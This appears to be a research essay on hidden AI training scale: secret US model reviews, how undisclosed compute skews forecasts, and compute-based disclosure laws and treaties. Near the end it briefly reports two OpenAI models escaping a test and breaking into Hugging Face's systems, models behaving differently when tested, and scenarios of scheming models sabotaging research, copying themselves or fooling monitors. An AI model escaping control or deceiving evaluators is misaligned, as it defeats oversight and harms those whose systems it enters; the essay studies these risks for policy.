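The most recent evidence about government programmes concerns the testing of companies' models, and much of it comes from leaks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary review. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

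The government was already intervening more forcefully. The Center for American Progress says that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. The think tank calls the result de facto licensing. It opposes the administration politically, but OpenAI confirmed the government's request in its announcement.

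Officials finished the framework at the start of August and presented it to leading companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents from unnamed sources:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- It excludes open models.
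- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every user, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

The limit on employees' access is unusual because it affects internal deployment, which many earlier proposals overlooked, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). But the 30 days come just before release, when staff may already have used the model for months. A model that a company never plans to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might not go through the review. The order lets developers ask about models still under development but does not require them to.

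Publishing the framework might not reveal much about scale either. The order bases its threshold on cyber capabilities and does not mention training compute. A list of the models officials had reviewed would be more useful, because it would show that those models existed.

Attempts to obtain the Trump administration's rules for AI model release have produced very little. Protect Democracy filed a request in August and sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that almost everything was redacted except the names of two White House technology officials. The rules were still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*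 (2026).

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the administration has since agreed an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers and created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to implement it. The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Hashim and colleagues add that frontier developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

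In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". This suggests that the review goes further than the published order. After Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, the administration asked them to pause that work.

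Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause such research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts could be true if the request came from another part of the administration. The claim about rejected models is harder to assess because VandeHei named neither the models nor the reasons. If the claim is right, officials know of unreleased models that are not on any public list.

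### Where the record is silent

The US government has not disclosed the threshold for a covered frontier model, which models it has reviewed or the results of those reviews. The contracts and programmes described above do not show how much compute agencies use for classified AI, or whether an intelligence agency has trained a large model from scratch. The Chinese procurement studies rely on notices that the PLA chose to publish, so they cannot show this for China either.

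A secret training run would not necessarily be visible in published budgets. The United States publishes the total budget for its intelligence agencies, which was $106.3 billion in the 2024 financial year, but classifies nearly all the detail. Buying 29,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $870 million, or 0.8% of that total. Renting them for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, or just over 0.1%.

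The encryption story shows that several organisations can keep a shared secret. VandeHei writes that the companies and the administration had discussed the matter privately since the summer, and that it stayed secret for months. A project inside one agency, whose staff could go to prison for talking, might stay secret longer.

The more likely a secret programme would be to come to light, the more reassuring it is to hear nothing about one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% estimate that a government has secretly trained a frontier model. If such a project would have had a 50% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 5%. If the chance were only 10%, the estimate should fall only to 9%. The research on detection suggests that the chance of discovery is fairly high for a new, undisguised 40-megawatt site and much lower for a few thousand chips in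 an ordinary building or a training run inside an existing classified data centre.

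## How hidden scale distorts forecasts

Most forecasts of AI progress extend past trends in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability, using data that come nearly all from released models. Secrecy makes those data late and incomplete. It also leads forecasters to credit progress to the wrong cause, because if they overestimate how much compute a developer used, they will underestimate how much its methods improved. In November 2026 a report from inside Anthropic did much to persuade one group of forecasters that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

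### What forecasters extrapolate

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, which is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a new model. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, the model's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires and extends the trend to find when it will reach that amount.

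Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, first set its milestones using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But nobody knew how long a horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether horizons would start to grow faster. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other measures, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at leading companies. Outsiders can test the horizons of released models themselves, but figures for the speed-up come largely from the companies and their staff.

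### Late data and missing models

Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 was about twelve weeks of progress ahead of its best public one. The faster AI improves, the more a forecaster who sees only public models will underestimate internal ones. If time horizons double every seven months, a horizon of 10 hours for the best public model implies about 13 hours for the best internal one. If they double every 3.5 months, it implies about 17 hours.

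A company's delay in disclosing its progress distorts the measured pace only if the delay changes. If the delay shrinks from six months to three over a year, the public sees 15 months of progress in 12, and the trend looks 25% too fast. If it grows from three months to six, the trend looks 25% too slow. Outsiders also learn late about turning points. Cotra and Denain date the start of the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026, but the company did not publish the data until November.

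Databases add a further delay. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, left 2024 out of their trend because Epoch AI's database ran some months behind releases. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports a slight fall since 2021 in the yearly number of notable models with compute estimates. Its central projection extends the average growth since 2010, 18% a year, and reaches 162 new models in 2030. If the fall is only a reporting lag, growth was closer to 25% a year, and the projection for 2030 rises to 310 new models.

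Forecasters also count only the models they know about. Epoch AI's database of notable models includes a model only if it is public and also highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 qualified as notable. It assumed that the missing models were mostly smaller ones, because the public would probably know about the largest. That assumption now looks less safe, because Anthropic's two best models in late 2026 were unreleased.

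Missing models can also bias a trend upwards. The highest compute figures on record are for xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, but at least some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A trend fitted to the largest known runs may therefore overstate how much compute a frontier model needs.

### Crediting the wrong cause

Suppose a developer's best model improves in a year as much as if the developer had used ten times the compute with unchanged methods. That gain has two sources:

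growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Outsiders can estimate the left-hand side from test scores. If they believe training compute rose fivefold, in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend, they credit algorithms with 10 / 5, or a factor of 2. If compute really rose only 1.7-fold, algorithms contributed 10 / 1.7, or a factor of about 5.9. The table shows what each case implies if algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

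| | Compute rose fivefold | Compute rose 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 2-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Growth in effective compute over two years if training compute stays fixed | 4-fold | 35-fold |
| Time for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute to match the leader's present model | 40 months | 16 months |

The same public scores therefore support very different expectations. In the first case, a cap on the size of training runs would remove most of the progress, and a rival with little hardware would stay behind for years. In the second, about three-quarters of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) would continue under the cap. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks progress could even speed up without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

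Uncertainty this large is realistic. Epoch AI's compute range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, is so wide that a 2026 Claude model just below 10^26 FLOP could have used anywhere from about the same amount of compute to nine times as much.

The catch-up times in the table are optimistic for the rival because they assume that it starts with the leader's methods and gets each improvement as soon as the leader does. A leader that keeps its methods secret can stay ahead for longer. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that methods a company has discovered but not yet used can leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers.

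Some improvements also help more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods might only match the 2025 methods with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The smaller figure is a better guide to progress when compute stays fixed, and a rival with far less hardware might gain even less.

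Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from the first calculation, and wants companies to publish the data for the second. Only the developer can do either calculation reliably, because both require knowing the compute behind each model. But the results are ratios, so a company could publish them without disclosing any FLOP counts.

"Algorithms" is also a loose label for everything except compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 to train small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the factor of 2 in the example, but the experiment left out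 reinforcement learning, companies' private methods and anything that works only at large scale. The importance of data also affects how fast rivals catch up, because they can copy a recipe from a paper but have to collect or generate their own data if the leader keeps its data private.

Forecasters may have misjudged GPT-5 in this way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) observed that the year had brought no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's. But GPT-5's pretraining was probably not the large step up that outsiders imagined, though the model may have taken more compute in total. OpenAI's later figures suggest this, because GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training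 and the move to reasoning models. A reader who didn't know this could have concluded from the lack of large jumps that scale had stopped improving models.

### How many models will pass 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Two projections from spring 2025 forecast the number of large models. Kumar and Manning began with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of another analyst's forecast of 3.4-fold and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to serving users and running experiments. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, models within a factor of ten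 of the largest used 90% of training compute.

Epoch AI started from the largest training run instead. In its central scenario, the compute used for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion, and in the aggressive one it reaches about $1 trillion. The scenarios also differ in how many developers train models near the maximum size. Epoch AI counted a base model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are counted once.

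| Projection | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario. The projections are compatible. If Epoch AI's central count grew at a constant rate between 2027 and 2030, it would reach about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range.

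Kumar and Manning's assumption that 40% of compute goes to training released models is doubtful. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest that final training runs take only about 5% of its total compute (a tenth of the half that goes to R&D). A lower share means fewer large runs, unless total compute is larger than Kumar and Manning assumed.

Later counts are only a weak test of the forecasts. Kumar and Manning reported about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and Epoch AI's later list, most of it from mid-2025, has 33. But the two counts share a source and are only months apart. The central projection implies about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by January 2027, but the clearest known cases are still Grok-3 and Grok 4. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, which makes the conservative figure of 10 more plausible, although other developers may train less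 efficiently and need larger runs.

Developers could train large models without releasing them or publishing their compute, so a low public count would not prove that they had trained few. Both projections cover only models that become public, so greater secrecy could make the projections too high even if development went as expected.

Kumar and Manning also projected how many new models each year would be within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median projection is steady at 14 to 16. Anyone using this measure needs to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not publish.

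### What changed in November 2026

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward three times in 2026, although progress was slower than its scenario had predicted. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update brought the dates forward only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds at that point that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

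On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The METR report was the most important of their reasons.

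The group calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. That speed-up put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the earlier grading had found overall progress behind schedule. Both findings can be right, because the grading covered many measures of progress and the November comparison covered only the speed-up caused by AI.

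The group then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
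| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent, since most use figures from inside AI companies. If those figures exaggerate AI's contribution, several of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

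Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests why METR's figure of 80% could be too high. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose staff become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If research compute stays the same, effective labour has to rise 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If both inputs rise in equal proportion, each only has to double, and labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration.

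Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. AI's speed-up would then be about 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold. However, Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives but does not measure it. Anthropic's total spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You, but that total also pays for serving customers. What would slow the acceleration depends on whether AI or extra hardware caused it, and Tadepalli's explanation strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

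The same report also changed other people's expectations. The day after it appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on a draft of the article, so its agreement with their forecast is not independent confirmation.

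### How far public evidence constrains forecasts

One reply is that forecasters do not need inside information, because anyone can test released models and look up their prices. Public evidence did reveal much of the acceleration. As nostalgebraist notes, Epoch AI's public capabilities index shows Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025. Epoch AI also found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, which may explain the difference.

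Time horizons support the same conclusion. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally found that they doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR noted at the time that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only six data points. With more recent models, the doubling time fell to about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The AI Futures Project's spring update, which moved Kokotajlo's forecast date for automated programming earlier by well over a year, also came months before METR's team started work inside Anthropic.

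I find this reply convincing about how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, allowing for a delay of a few months. It is much weaker about why AI is improving, and long-range forecasts depend on the reason. If Anthropic sped up in late 2025 because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, the new pace could hold steady. If AI assistance was the main cause, each better model could speed up work on the next. The public scores so far fit both explanations.

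Prices also don't show how much compute a model took to train. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This is strong evidence that useful AI is spreading to people with less money. But a company can cut its prices because it has a smaller model, cheaper chips or better software for serving users, or because it accepts a lower profit.

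Public tests are also becoming harder to run. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast in public models and getting harder to measure. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, testers will need tasks ten times as long each year, and will have to measure how long people take to complete them.

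## How hidden scale limits oversight

Regulators can apply a rule about large AI models only if they know which models are large, and they mostly have to learn that from the developers. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to require developers to disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and to fine those that refuse. California requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but not on how much compute they used to train them. New York will do the same from January 2027. Both states' laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less.

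### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act has two thresholds for training compute. A model that can generate language counts as "general-purpose" above 10^23 FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Its developer then has to document it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, and the developer also has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

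*Annex XI* of the Act requires the documentation to include the number of parameters, the training compute, the length of training and the energy used. Most large developers refused to publish these figures for the transparency index. Under the Act, they must give the figures to regulators on request but do not have to publish them.

The notification rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model before its training ends. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrecy, but does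 not have to include compute figures.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. These rules may therefore not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, but doesn't require developers to publish that amount or the model's size. The threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California passed the law a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer that releases a frontier model has to publish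 basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They can redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why.

Under a separate provision of SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for example because a model escapes its developer's control. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

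New York's RAISE Act, in the final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of these provisions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also register their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Act does not require them to list their models, but the office running the register can ask for more information. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened. Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

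The US federal government tried to collect information about scale more directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report any plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Regulators could have compared the reports on models with the reports on clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for regular reporting.

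| Law | Public disclosure | Confidential disclosure to government | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data; list of systemic-risk models | Notification at 10^25 FLOP; model size, training compute and energy use; serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each released frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
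| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | None | Training plans; safety tests; location and power of large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of these laws would expose a secret government programme. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. The RAISE Act covers only people and nongovernmental organisations, and the EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

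### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce risks. It can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission may therefore already have compute figures that nobody else outside the companies has seen.

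The EU's AI Office has few people to study AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 on compliance and 38 on AI safety. Kumar and Manning's central projection was 165 public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would be more than four for each current member of the safety team.

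The Commission has been reluctant to share what it knows. In September a spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced", but the Commission would not say which versions of models were available in the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Sometimes it may know little more than the public. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post" (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

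The American states can impose much smaller fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged $1 million about every eight minutes, and 3% of that quarter's revenue would be about $510 million.

A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

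### Which models the thresholds miss

The thresholds differ by a factor of ten or more, so the same model can face strict rules in Europe and none in California. The table applies the thresholds to three models from earlier sections, assuming each is available in both places.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU documentation (10^23) | EU systemic-risk rules (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
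|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B | 5.7 × 10^23 (published) | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4 series | 7.3 × 10^25 (a guess) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 (an estimate) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is enough to make its company a "frontier developer" under SB 53, but most of the company's duties cover only its frontier models. If Vladimir Nesov's guesses are right, Anthropic has to report on its Mythos and Fable models but not on Opus 4.5 to 4.8, though it can include the smaller models voluntarily. A company that kept every model below the threshold would not be a frontier developer, however capable its models were.

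Any fixed threshold will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. At the two rates of algorithmic progress in the last section's example, it would take 10^25 FLOP after 16 or 40 months. The lower European threshold would therefore cover models with that capability for longer than the American ones, but it also covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission can change the European threshold without new legislation.

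A developer can also gain capability in ways that SB 53's count of training computation leaves out. The count includes the original training run and later modifications, but the law does not mention computation used to generate training data. A company could train a very large model, keep it private, and sell a smaller one trained on its answers. The smaller model might need no public report because it stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and the large one would need none because it was never released. The company would still have to summarise any assessment of the risks of using the large model internally.

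Regulators would struggle to notice if a developer failed to report a model above a compute threshold. Outside estimates of compute based on test scores are too rough to show whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. SB 53 does not require developers below its threshold to say so. The EU can ask for documents, but even honest developers may count compute differently. The Commission's Joint Research Centre says in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that a standard method is needed.

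### What this does to treaties

Some proposed treaties would limit dangerous AI development by having inspectors monitor large computing clusters. The proposals assume that nobody can train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. The table shows how long a training run would take on clusters of different sizes, if their H100s ran at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

| Cluster | 10^26 FLOP | A third as much | A tenth as much |
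|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 months | 3 months | 29 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 8 years | 2.7 years | 10 months |

If inspectors monitored every site with at least 10,000 H100s, someone with 1,000 would need eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. But if better methods cut the requirement to 10^25 FLOP, the same person could finish in ten months. Inspectors would then have to cover sites that draw about a megawatt, whose cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

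Monitoring large clusters would still slow the leading developers, who need them to run experiments and serve customers as well as for final training runs. It would also make a secret project's own research harder. The greatest danger is a small project that copies methods developed elsewhere, so a treaty might also have to restrict who can publish or use the best training methods. This restriction would be harder to verify than a count of chips, and many researchers would object to it.

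No such treaty is in force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The Trump administration opposes international regulation.

### Alternatives to a compute threshold

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Each of the main alternatives does badly on at least one of these criteria.

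| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | Only roughly | Efficient models |
| Capability tests | No | For released models | Abilities the tests do not reveal |
| Cost of the training run | Roughly | Rarely | Runs on cheap or company-owned chips |
| Company revenue or research spending | Usually | For companies that publish accounts | New or small developers, and governments |

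Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model for its abilities, and under the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document from early 2026 put work on the detailed criteria among the Commission's lower priorities. The unpublished American review framework also uses capability.

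The main weakness of such tests is that a developer can run them only once the model exists, when someone could already steal it. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Only the developer and the evaluators it chooses can test an unreleased model.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators then replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue requirement, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A fixed dollar threshold covers fewer models as chips get cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and at $1 it pays for twice as much. A company that owns its chips also has some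 freedom in how much of their cost it assigns to a particular run.

A rule that applied to companies rather than individual models could cover all of a company's models, including unreleased ones and those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The current $500 million revenue test does not do this because it applies only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. Revenue alone would be a poor test because it would cover large companies that do little AI research and miss a well-funded start-up that sells nothing.

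Spending on research compute would be a better guide. A threshold of $500 million a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024, when it spent $5 billion, but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which each spent less than $250 million. Legislators could combine this rule with a compute threshold, so that large developers had to report on all their important models and smaller developers had to report on any unusually large run.

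### Why internal models need their own rules

A better threshold would not help much if developers only had to disclose a model when they released it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why testing a model just before release comes too late for some risks. While the company is still using the model privately, someone may steal it or an employee may misuse it. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. METR compares developing such models to work on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone has a product to sell.

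*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have growing reasons to use their best models internally. A company that automates its own research can increase its lead and use that lead to automate more, so it may decide to release less. The Apollo Research report concentrates on two dangers. In one, a company unknowingly gives its research to a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues its own goals and influences later models. In the other, a company's rapid private progress gives it enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

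Both scenarios are about future systems, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little public information exists about how companies use AI internally. This lack of information is also part of their argument, since it leaves outsiders unable to tell how close the dangers are. They recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict who can use the strongest models and set up internal oversight bodies. They also want companies to give government agencies a document on each advanced model's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins.

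Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them, "deploying" a model could be read to include internal use. But SB 53, which California passed later, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report. The separate summaries of internal risk provide some of this information, but only to the regulator.

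### What a report on internal models could contain

SB 53 does not specify what those summaries should contain. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, calls for information on how a model has been used to develop or evaluate other models, but gives little further detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of questions about any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it.

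| Category | Example of a question | Main objection | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Rivals learn about new models early | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay |
| Usage | Do the models work without human steering for minutes, hours or days? | The answer reveals how the company works | Publish a broad summary |
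| Safety mitigations | Have testers tried to make a model fool its monitors? | Attackers or the model itself could exploit the details | Share the details only with trusted reviewers |
| Governance | Which staff can use the models, and for what? | Weak controls embarrass the company | Allow confidential reviews |

Anthropic disclosed that it held a 24-hour period of safety testing before wide internal use of Mythos Preview. Readers can use this to judge how cautious the company was without learning anything about how it trained the model.

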